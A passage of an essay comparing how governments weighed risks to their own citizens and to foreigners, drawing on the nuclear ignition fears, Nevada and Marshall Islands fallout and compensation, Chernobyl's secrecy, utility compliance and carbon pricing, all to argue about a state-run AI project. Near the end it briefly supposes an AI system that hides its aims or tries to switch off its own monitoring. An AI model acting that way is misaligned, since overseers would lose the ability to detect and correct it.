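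Bethe soon found that Teller had underestimated how quickly hot air loses energy. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Fusing nitrogen nuclei release fast particles, which heat the nuclei around them. But the hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away. Air is transparent to that radiation, so the energy escapes.

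Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602. Wherever they lacked a measurement, they chose the most dangerous assumption. Nobody knew how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, for example, so they assumed that every collision caused a reaction. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius to that temperature. That would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than one kilogram.

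The three physicists concluded that no self-propagating reaction "is likely to be started", as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But they wrote that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres could still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, or at least three if the report was drafted before that summer's tests.

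The famous figure for the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere comes from Arthur Compton, who oversaw the bomb research in 1942. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton decided the project should continue only if the chance of ignition was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that he approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of nine, and the first is a limit set in advance while the second is a calculated result.

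Bethe accepted neither. When another physicist, H. C. Dudley, revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible". Soon after the war, according to Time, he had told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely". The physics supports Bethe's view that no one calculated such odds, since it yields a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. A figure like three in a million could only have been someone's guess at the chance that the physicists had overlooked something.

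Suppose Compton did set the limit at three in a million. About 140 million people lived in the United States in 1945, and about 2.3 billion in the world. At today's official $11.8 million per life, a three-in-a-million chance of killing every American is an expected loss of about $5 billion, and the same chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about $81 billion. Ending a world war sooner was worth much more than either sum. So an owner would have gone ahead, and accepted a higher risk than Compton did, whether it counted only Americans or everyone.

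Very few people took part in the decision. Serber later recalled that the question ended up in a document sent to Washington, where officials kept noticing it and asking about it. But secrecy prevented public debate, and nobody asked the neutral countries whether they would accept the risk. The physicists were careful anyway, perhaps because they and their families would have died with everyone else.

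According to Nautilus, however, Compton and Oppenheimer felt that they had no option but to press ahead while the calculations went on, in case German scientists built a bomb first. Yet Compton told Buck that Nazi rule would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind", so he saw a limit to the risk that competition with a rival could justify. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, but the project continued, now with the aim of using the bomb against Japan.

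### Nevada for the small bombs, the Pacific for the large

Officials could choose who would be at risk from fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air, but not who would die if the atmosphere caught fire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) counts 1,054 American nuclear tests up to 1992, including 928 in Nevada and 106 in the Pacific. Of the Nevada tests, 100 were in the open air, and the largest of those, in 1957, yielded 74 kilotons, equal to 74,000 tons of TNT. The largest American test, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, yielded 15 megatons, about 200 times as much.

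The total yields are just as lopsided. The 67 tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958 had a combined yield of 108 megatons, according to Pevec's *The Marshall Islands nuclear claims tribunal*. Even if all 100 open-air tests in Nevada had been as large as the largest, their combined yield would have been only 7.4 megatons.

The United States had captured the Marshall Islands from Japan during the war. From 1947 it governed them as a trust territory on behalf of the United Nations, and it promised to "protect the inhabitants against the loss of their lands and resources". The navy had already moved the people of Bikini off their atoll in 1946, and it moved those of Enewetak the following year. The government exploding the bombs was also responsible for protecting the Marshallese, who were not American citizens and had no state of their own to represent them.

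Testing in the Pacific was slow and expensive because each series needed a naval task force. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and war broke out in Korea in 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme, wanted a site closer to its laboratories. A navy survey had favoured the coast of North Carolina, where the wind would carry fallout to sea. But the government already owned a bombing range in the Nevada desert, which was close to Los Alamos, and few people lived nearby. President Truman approved the Nevada site in December 1950, and the first bomb went off there less than six weeks later.

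In an early Los Alamos study, *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, Reines judged the feasibility of nuclear tests by their possible effect on "American lives, well-being, and property". In practice, this meant keeping the bombs small and waiting for the right wind. Las Vegas lay 65 miles south of the test site and Los Angeles beyond it, so test managers preferred days when the wind blew towards the ranches and small towns of eastern Nevada and southern Utah, where fewer American citizens lived.

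An impartial planner would also have exploded a 15-megaton bomb as far as possible from large populations, so sending the largest bombs to the Pacific does not by itself show that the government discounted foreigners' lives. The use of Nevada is harder to explain if the government gave its citizens' lives full weight. It could have kept every test in the Pacific, but it exposed Americans to fallout to save time and money.

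American government scientists later estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers across the United States, with a range of about 11,000 to more than 200,000. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2004 that the tests in the Marshall Islands would cause about 530 cancers among 14,000 exposed people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*. Scientists at the institute lowered the figure to about 170 in 2010. By these estimates, the programme caused cancer in many more Americans than Marshallese, although each exposed islander faced a far greater risk.

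### Castle Bravo

The designers of Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. It contributed a great deal, and the explosion on 1 March 1954 was two and a half times as large as planned. The ignition calculation had much wider margins than the yield calculation, but the mistake is a reason to distrust any claim that a new weapon has only a three-in-a-million chance of behaving unexpectedly.

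The commanders went ahead with the test even though forecasters had told them the night before that winds at some altitudes were blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles to the east. White ash fell on Rongelap for hours, and children played in it. Within days people had burns and were vomiting, and later their hair fell out.

The military evacuated its own men before the islanders. It removed 28 American servicemen, who were running a weather station on the nearby atoll of Rongerik, about a day and a half after the explosion. It took the 82 Marshallese on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae away after about two days, and finished evacuating some 160 people from Utrik, farther east, after about three. The servicemen may have left sooner partly because they had a radiation meter, which went off the scale, and could radio for help. But the navy could, at very little cost,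 have moved all the islanders before the 1954 test, as it had moved the people of Rongelap in 1946 for two bombs hundreds of times smaller.

Afterwards, American doctors studied the exposed islanders under a programme called Project 4.1. In October 2026, the Marshall Islands delegation told the UN Human Rights Council that the doctors had experimented on people without their consent, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026).

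A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, was fishing about 80 miles from Bikini, outside the zone the Americans had told ships to avoid, when ash covered its deck. All 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The boat's contaminated tuna set off a panic in Japanese fish markets and then a petition against hydrogen bombs with more than 30 million signatures. In January 1955, ten months after the test, the United States paid Japan $2 million, which it called a gift, and admitted no legal liability.

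The islanders had also protested, petitioning the UN's Trusteeship Council in 1954 for an immediate end to the tests. Testing continued until 1958, as the UN Human Rights Council (2022) noted in a resolution. The United States held 50 of its 67 Marshall Islands tests after the Trusteeship Council had heard the petition.

### Why the Nevada victims lost in court

The Nevada victims could at least sue in their own country's courts. In 1979 nearly 1,200 people sued over some 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on fallout. The trial judge, Bruce Jenkins, heard 24 claims as a sample and in 1984 found the government liable in nine. Monson (1985), in *Allen v. United States*, describes the landmark 215-page opinion, which covered nuclear physics as well as law.

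Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue the state without its permission. Congress gave permission in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the federal government for negligence much as they would sue a private person. But the Act exempts any "discretionary function", meaning a decision that the law leaves to an official's judgment, even if the official abuses that judgment. The victims argued that this exception protected only high-level policy, such as the decision to test at all, and not the work of the safety officers on the ground. Jenkins agreed, but a few weeks later the Supreme Court rejected that distinction in a case about aircraft inspections.

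In *Allen v. United States* (1987), three Tenth Circuit judges therefore reversed all nine awards. Congress had told the AEC to protect public health but had let it decide how, and the victims could not identify a specific safety rule that the test staff had broken. The victims had shown only that the government could have made better plans, which the judges thought was "probably correct" but not enough. The judges held that negligence was irrelevant, that officials had balanced public safety against national security, and that courts should not question the result.

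This gives an agency an incentive to keep its safety duties vague. It is immune if they are vague, but if it writes itself a strict rule, such as a duty to measure every resident's exposure, anyone harmed when its staff ignore the rule may be able to sue. Judge Monroe McKay, who agreed with the outcome only because precedent required it, complained that the principle "the king can do no wrong" had survived American independence. He also listed the trial judge's findings, including that the AEC had given radiation badges to only some residents and had chosen not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

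The Ninth Circuit had already used the same exception in *Begay v. United States* (1985) to block claims by uranium miners whom the government had failed to warn. Congress also made the government the defendant in suits against the private contractors that had helped run the tests, which closed off those suits because the government could claim immunity.

A private owner with the same record would have had to pay the victims, at least until its money ran out. The American government could easily have paid them, but the law did not require it to. For harms on the scale of the Nevada fallout, state ownership therefore removed a deterrent that would have worked on a large firm.

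### Two compensation funds

The remaining route to compensation was through Congress, which passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990, 39 years after the first Nevada test. Claimants don't have to prove that fallout caused their illness. RECA originally paid $50,000 to each "downwinder", a person who had lived in a listed area near the test site and later developed a listed cancer, and $75,000 to each person who had taken part in tests.

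The law expired in 2024. Congress revived it in 2025 and raised both payments to $100,000. It also extended the law to people who had lived near nuclear waste in four states and to the downwinders of the Trinity test in New Mexico, who had waited 80 years. By late August 2026 the government had approved about $3.4 billion for just under 52,000 claims since 1990. Spending under the revived law rose from $212 million in April 2026 (US Department of Justice, *Awards to Date 04/13/2026*, 2026) to more than $1 billion by that November (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department Surpasses $1B In Awards Under Reauthorized Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, 2026).

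About 5,000 Marshallese also sued in the early 1980s, and at first they did better than the people of Utah. The government tried to have their claims dismissed, but many survived, including claims for the taking of their land and for breach of contract. In 1986 the islands became self-governing under a Compact of Free Association with the United States. The compact ended the lawsuits and provided $150 million in a "full and final settlement". A new Nuclear Claims Tribunal would decide who received compensation and how much.

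The negotiators had fixed the size of the fund before the tribunal heard any claims, and had assumed it would earn 12% a year. It was supposed to pay out $270 million over 15 years and keep its original capital. Instead it earned about $160 million, and the tribunal had to spend the capital. By the end of 2004 the tribunal had awarded more than $87 million for injuries to 1,917 people and paid $71.7 million of that. More than 40% of the recipients had died before getting their full award.

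Claims for land were much larger. The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded the people of Bikini $563 million, and Briscoe (2025) puts its total property awards at $2.3 billion. Almost none of that has been paid. The tribunal ran out of money in 2009, with $2.2 billion in property awards and more than $23 million in injury awards unpaid, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*.

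| | Americans under RECA | Marshallese under the tribunal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for illness | $100,000 for downwinders since 2025, $50,000 before | Varied by disease; average award about $45,000, of which about $37,000 paid by the end of 2004 |
| Total for illness | About $3.4 billion approved by August 2026 | About $72 million paid by the end of 2004 |
| Awards for land | None | About $2.3 billion, almost all unpaid |
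| Source of the money | General tax revenue | A fixed fund, exhausted in 2009 |

Until 2025, the sums per sick person were fairly similar under RECA and the tribunal. The tribunal's rules were in some ways more generous, since it covered more diseases, accepted claims from every island and gave half-awards to the children of exposed mothers. The two schemes differed much more in their payments for land and in what happened when the money ran short. When RECA's fund was too small for its claims in 2001, Congress added the money needed within the same fiscal year. The Marshall Islands petitioned for about $3.3 billion more in 2000. The Bush administration rejected the petition's legal basis in 2004, and Congress has never granted the request.

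The American government had some reasonable objections. The Congressional Research Service found that the tribunal's method for valuing lost land was sound in principle, but that the tribunal had used inflated rents and probably awarded too much. The Marshallese also wanted the land cleaned up to a stricter radiation limit than the United States generally applies at its own weapons sites. American spending also went well beyond the tribunal. By 2004 the United States had spent between $520 million and $550 million on nuclear compensation, health care, clean-up and resettlement in the islands, although Marshallese officials said that much of this had paid for research that served American interests. The American government puts its total at more than $1 billion in today's money. It awarded about as much to its own residents in the 16 months after July 2025.

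RECA offers the clearest comparison between American and Marshallese victims, because the same explosion could have exposed both. An American serviceman who cleaned contaminated ships after a test at Bikini and later developed thyroid cancer can claim $100,000. A woman from Rongelap with the same cancer from the same test cannot claim anything under RECA, and the Marshall Islands' own tribunal has no money. The islands' government was "astounded" to be left out when Congress considered an earlier expansion of the law, according to PINA's *Marshalls ‘astounded’ at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023).

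### Why open-air testing stopped

These payments could not have made officials more careful in the 1950s, because nobody then expected to make them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, ended their open-air testing. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them to continue underground.

Harm at home mattered. Strontium-90 from fallout fell on pastures, passed into milk and settled in children's bones, because the body treats it like calcium. Volunteers in St. Louis collected thousands of baby teeth so that scientists could measure it. In a televised speech on the treaty, President Kennedy spoke of children with cancer in their bones. But fear of fallout had been growing since Bravo, and it hadn't been enough to end testing in 1956, when Adlai Stevenson campaigned for president on stopping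 hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily.

Protest abroad had a weaker effect. After Bravo, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to all testing, and neutral countries kept up the pressure through the UN. This pressure helped push the three nuclear powers into a voluntary pause in 1958, when each wanted to look like the peacemaker. The Soviet Union broke the pause in 1961, and the United States returned to open-air testing the following spring.

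After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted an agreement they could reach quickly. A ban on all tests proved impossible because the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory to check for underground explosions, and the Soviet Union would accept only a few. A ban on open-air tests needed no inspectors, since aircraft and monitoring stations could detect those tests from far away. American commanders supported this narrower treaty on condition that underground testing continued at full pace, and the United States kept testing underground until 1992.

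Concern for health and strategy are hard to separate because both led to the 1963 test ban treaty. The tests that spread the most fallout were also the easiest to detect. Fear of fallout probably explains why the treaty was popular enough to pass the Senate by 80 votes to 19, while strategy better explains its timing and why it still allowed underground tests. The government had not protected its citizens from fallout in 1951 or 1953, when doing so would have slowed the weapons programme, but by 1963 it could protect them with little military disadvantage.

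### Citizenship or political weight?

The United States compensated Japan and the people of Rongelap for its nuclear tests before it compensated its own citizens downwind in Utah, so citizenship did not decide who was paid first. Japan received its payment within a year of the Bravo test. Congress voted money for the people of Rongelap in 1964, about $11,000 each. Utah's downwinders received $50,000 each in 1990, which had roughly the same purchasing power as the Rongelap payment.

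One explanation is that the cause of the Lucky Dragon crew's burns was obvious, whereas a cancer caused by fallout in Utah could not be told apart from any other cancer. Japan was also an important ally whose anger could seriously damage the United States. Utah's downwinders could vote, but they were few, and for decades they could not prove that the tests had made them ill.

RECA's eligibility rules suggest the same conclusion. The people of Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, are US citizens who say that fallout from the Marshall Islands reached them. They elect no voting member of Congress, and the 2025 expansion of RECA left them out. The expansion did cover 21 ZIP codes in Missouri, whose senator Josh Hawley had led the campaign for it.

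Other nuclear powers also tested near people with little influence. Britain tested in the Australian desert and on Pacific islands, but never in the open air at home. France used Algeria and then Polynesia. The Soviet Union tested on its own territory, in Kazakhstan, and told the people living nearby almost nothing. Small populations far from the capital tend to have little political power, but testing near them also exposes fewer people, so an impartial planner might have chosen some of the same sites. But that planner would have evacuated Rongelap before Bravo and tested the milk in Utah, since neither would have cost much.

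So the American government treated foreigners worse than citizens, most clearly over the evacuation and the unpaid awards. But it also gave its own citizens much less than full weight, at least when few of them were affected and national security was at stake. The state's 2.5% risk threshold is based on the assumption that it valued every American life in full. If it gave those lives a tenth of that value, the threshold would rise to about 20%.

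The ignition scare is some reason to expect officials to behave better when a danger threatens everyone, because they and their families could be victims too. By contrast, the people who decided on Bravo were on ships and in bunkers, and had planned for their own safety.

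## Harm to a state's own citizens: Chernobyl and American public utilities

American officials could defend the fallout over Utah as necessary for national security. That defense isn't available for a civilian power station, which exists to supply electricity to the people who live around it. If a state takes harm to its own citizens into account in any setting, it should do so when it runs civilian power stations.

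### One owner for the design, the plant and the inspectors

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, was responsible for designing the reactor, an RBMK. The Ministry of Power ran the station, and no private firm had a stake in it. A state committee had overseen safety since 1983. But according to *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the record of a secret meeting of the country's leaders that July, the government had formed the committee from a unit of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

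Operators shut down a reactor by lowering in control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. In the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below most of the rods. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod started down and the graphite pushed the water aside, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before it slowed down. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

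Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered this in 1983. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and promised to change the design, but never did. The designers also said they would stop operators from withdrawing the rods completely, but didn't. The warning reached the plants but was not included in the operators' instructions. The Chernobyl staff also did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at an RBMK in Leningrad, which some experts now see as a forerunner of the Chernobyl accident.

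On the night of the explosion, the operators were running a safety test. They let the reactor's power fall much too low, then withdrew nearly all the rods to bring it back up. The reactor blew up seconds after they gave the order to shut it down. The IAEA's experts think the rods were probably decisive, though they also blame the operators for changing the test as they went along.

Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who led the investigation, told the Politburo that the designers had put the reactor's economics first. Soviet reactors had made 1,042 emergency shutdowns in five years, 104 of them at Chernobyl, yet the leadership of the Ministry of Power had not discussed nuclear safety since 1983.

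By one estimate, the accident had cost $128 billion by 1997, most of it borne by the Soviet Union and the countries that succeeded it. Soon after the accident, engineers fitted every remaining RBMK with better control rods, which they could have done three years earlier. The state bore the harm but did not internalize it in its decisions, because the officials who left the rods unchanged were accountable for output and cost. A Soviet court later jailed the plant's director and five colleagues, but none of the designers stood trial.

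### Who heard about it, and when

Most of the plant's workers lived in Pripyat, a new city of nearly 50,000 people about two miles away. According to the historian Adam Higginbotham's *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, the plant's director sent the authorities a report that greatly understated the radiation. That evening the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations for an evacuation with 1,125 buses. The buses did not take people away until the next afternoon, 36 hours after the explosion.

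On Monday 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear plant north of Stockholm. Managers suspected a leak at the plant and sent away about 800 staff, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. Measurements elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland, together with the wind direction, soon pointed to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. That evening Soviet television finally broadcast a 14-second statement, according to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*. The CIA also first heard of the accident from Sweden, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya 2020).

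The secrecy continued for years. In May the Soviet health ministry told Ukrainian doctors not to mention radiation in the diagnoses of patients who had been exposed to it but did not have acute radiation sickness. The day after the Politburo heard about the design flaws, the KGB circulated a list of secret topics that began with "the true reasons for the accident". At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet scientists blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators. International experts accepted this account in the report attached to the IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986), and revised it only in 1992.

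Estimates of the share of radioactive caesium that fell outside the Soviet Union range from about a quarter to about half. The people nearest the plant received the highest doses, so the share of the harm that occurred abroad was probably smaller. Even if it was half, and Soviet citizens got all the electricity, g would be 1 and h would be 0.5 in the earlier notation, so a state that ignored foreigners would accept only twice the odds of disaster that an impartial owner would. Indifference to foreigners therefore explains little of what went wrong, and a Soviet state that gave full weight to Soviet lives would have fixed the control rods.

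In September 1986 the IAEA's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later. If an accident could send dangerous radiation across a border, the state responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although a state may choose to report them. The convention does not require a government to warn its own people.

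It is hard to say how much of this was due to state ownership. State-owned companies have run most of France's reactors for decades without a comparable accident, and a private company owned the Fukushima plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011. The Soviet state also controlled the press and the courts, so no journalist or judge could force the designers to act. Chernobyl shows that a state can own a dangerous project, expect most of the harm to fall on its own people and still neglect a cheap precaution. It does not show how often that happens, or whether it happens in democracies.

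### Public and private plants under the same law

The United States offers better evidence on democracies, because public agencies and private firms there often do the same job under the same rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro 2015) compares how well the two obey the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The clean air data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. The drinking water data run from 2010 to 2013 and cover all 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people, about 89% of which were public.

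They then estimated how much ownership mattered after accounting for other differences, such as a facility's size, water source and past violations, and the income and ethnic makeup of its county.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 1 percentage point more likely (9% above the average rate) | Yes |
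| Serious clean air violation in a given year | 1 percentage point more likely (20% above the average rate) | Yes |
| Health violations by a water utility | 0.02 more a year (14% of the average) | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations by a water utility | 0.18 more a year (29% of the average) | Yes |
| Fine for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
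| Formal action against a water utility after a violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The drinking water results bear most directly on the argument about ownership, because the people who own a city's water utility through their local government also drink its water. Almost none of the harm falls on outsiders. If public ownership made owners take that harm into account, public utilities should have fewer health violations than private ones, but they have slightly more.

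The differences are small. An extra 0.02 health violations a year means one more at each utility every 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro included all types of large air polluters, instead of only power plants and hospitals, they could no longer distinguish the effect of ownership from chance. Some health violations come from polluted rivers rather than bad management, so they put more weight on missed tests and late reports. Some towns may also knowingly prefer cheaper water to perfect compliance, which would mean they had accepted the risk to themselves rather than overlooked it. The study therefore provides some evidence that public owners are slightly less careful, and none that they are more careful.

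Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by the different incentives of public and private managers. A private utility that needs new equipment can usually recover the cost from its customers. The manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise rates, and voters dislike higher bills. A public agency also risks less by breaking the rules, because it has no share price that could fall and may have allies in the legislature. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

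Regulators also have less reason to punish a public agency. A fine takes money from the public the regulator is trying to protect, and no regulator can close a town's only water supply. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

The point about money would not apply well to a government AI project. Water boards struggle to raise funds, but a project that the president considered vital to national security could probably buy all the safety equipment its managers wanted. They would be short of time, though, and would resist any test that delayed them.

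The finding about punishment would apply all too well to a federal AI project. Most public facilities in the study belong to towns and counties, and federal or state officials regulate them from outside, whereas a federal AI project and its inspectors would both work for the president. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it had a similar conflict, both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating the safety of civilian reactors, but the weapons plants stayed under the agency that ran them, and the government still spends billions of dollars a year cleaning up their waste. However, nationalization would remove an independent regulator only if the private labs would otherwise have had one with the power to punish them.

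### When rulers gain from protecting people

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of when leaders look after the public, based on two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition may be tens of millions of voters in a democracy, whereas in the Soviet Union it was closer to a few hundred senior officials.

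Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend, either on payments to supporters or on a safety measure worth $500 to every person in the country. If 1,000 supporters keep the leader in office, each can receive $1 million, and they will prefer the money. If the leader needs 50 million voters, the payments come to $20 each, and the voters will prefer the safety measure. The leader does better by protecting the public once staying in office takes more than 2 million supporters.

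Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the best-known statistical tests of selectorate theory left out important variables, which biased the results. Two of the theory's founders, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, have since built a new measure of coalition size. In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), they test it on 30 measures of what governments provide and report that it generally did better than eight standard measures of democracy.

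Coalitions can also shrink. Smith (2022) predicts that a leader who fears a coup will rely on fewer people, while one who fears a popular uprising will share power more widely. In the earlier *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders facing unrest were more likely to cut freedoms and public services if their revenue came from sources that need little work from citizens, such as oil or foreign aid. A state-owned AI system that did most of a country's work would be such a source. The government would depend less on taxpayers, and perhaps less on soldiers and officials, so it would have less reason to protect them.

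Threats to a government often differ from threats to its people. A virus made with an AI system could kill a million Americans and leave the government in office, while a rival's lead in military AI could seriously alarm that government without killing anyone. Its leaders might therefore accept a large risk of such a virus to avoid a small risk of falling behind. The interests of rulers and citizens are more closely aligned when an AI system might escape human control, as they were when people feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

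The Soviet leaders worried about their standing. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), taken by Gorbachev's adviser at the July meeting, records Gorbachev complaining that there had not even been enough radiation meters, but also warning against letting people "scorn us". Keeping the causes secret protected the leaders' standing for a while, but it failed in the end. Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl had done more than anything else to open up free expression, until the system could not go on.

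### What American voters reward

The theory assumes that supporters notice when a leader protects them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this on American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It matched each county's votes with its damage from storms, floods and other natural disasters, and with federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief spending covers losses after a disaster, while preparedness spending funds measures such as flood protection beforehand.

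A president's party that raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. Only payments made directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, had this effect. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, even when the government finished the projects within one presidential term.

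Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, even though preparedness was the better investment. Each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next four years and about $15 over the life of the project it funded.

A government that refuses to spend $1 to prevent $15 of damage treats that damage as worth less than a fifteenth of its real value. If the state in the earlier example valued its citizens' lives at a fifteenth of the official figure, its risk threshold would rise from 2.5% to about 28%. The threshold would reach the firm's 50% if the state valued them at about a thirty-ninth. This is only a rough illustration. The $15 is an average, and the best projects probably came first, so the next dollar would prevent less damage. Governments may also take more care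 over lives than over houses and crops.

Voters may not deserve all the blame. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes without asking people what they wanted. In their own large national surveys, 69% of respondents preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Majorities still favoured more prevention when it meant higher taxes, and ballot measures to pay for it passed as often as measures on other subjects.

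Both findings can be true. People may want prevention but fail to reward it because they rarely hear about it, whereas they receive relief cheques after a week of television coverage. Politicians may also misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research showing that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. If ignorance is the problem, publicity could fix it for flood defences, but the safety work of a secret AI project would be much harder to publicize.

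### Which AI harms voters would see in time

Democracies do answer for harm that people can see. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a democracy with a free press, and Healy and Malhotra cite research finding that Indian politicians respond more vigorously to crises where the media are more active. After Chernobyl, Sweden told its citizens what it knew and restricted contaminated food within days, though its government had not caused the accident and so had no blame to avoid.

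Many harms from AI would reach voters early and in small amounts. People notice when they lose their jobs, when a data centre raises their electricity bills or when a scammer uses a cloned voice to cheat their parents out of money. They can complain and vote while there is still time to fix the problem. If the government owned the lab, they would also know whom to blame. For such harms, a democratic national owner might well be more careful than a private one.

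A catastrophe might give no such warning. An engineered virus would become visible when people fell ill, possibly weeks after it started to spread, and a system that hid its aims might give no sign at all. Any near misses, such as a model giving a tester working instructions for a weapon or trying to switch off its own monitoring, would happen inside the lab, as the Leningrad accident happened inside a power station.

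Private labs have reasons to hide near misses too. But victims can sue a firm and obtain its documents, and its staff can usually talk to a regulator without committing a crime. Officials running a national project could classify the same incident, and anyone who revealed it might go to prison. Other countries probably would not notice either. Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, but no instrument abroad can detect a failed safety test. Congress could require the project to report near misses to a committee with security clearance, though the committee would still depend on the project's staff to disclose them.

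## Carbon and rivers: how far governments count harm abroad

Governments failed to protect their own citizens from fallout in Utah and from the flawed control rods at Chernobyl. It is harder to tell from a disaster whether states also ignore harm to foreigners, because we can't observe the same accident with the border in a different place. Pollution allows a better comparison. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and the American government has priced that damage both with and without counting harm to foreigners. Rivers carry waste one way across a border, so researchers can compare pollution in the water a government's own people use with pollution in the water that flows to its neighbours.

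### What one more ton costs

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value a government assigns to the damage from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. If a regulation prevents a million tons of emissions and the value is $50 per ton, officials add $50 million to the regulation's benefits.

GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the calculation. Analysts project population, economic growth and emissions as far ahead as the year 2300, then repeat the projection with one extra ton of carbon dioxide emissions. They use models to estimate how much the extra ton adds to the carbon dioxide in the air, how much that warms the planet, and what the warming costs in lost crops, flooded property, illness and air conditioning (less what people save on heating). Finally, they discount each future loss, shrinking it by a fixed percentage for every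 year until it happens. A $100 loss a century from now is worth about $14 today at 2% a year, $5 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%.

Most American agencies left carbon emissions out of their cost-benefit analyses until 2008, when the Ninth Circuit ruled that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had acted arbitrarily by giving them no dollar value in a fuel economy rule. Agencies then set their own values, from $0 to $159 a ton. In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group to agree on a single value. The group counted damage worldwide, reasoning that each ton does harm everywhere and that the United States could not solve the problem alone.

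| Administration | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value of a ton emitted in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obama | Worldwide | 3% | $50 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 3% | $7 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 7% | $1 |
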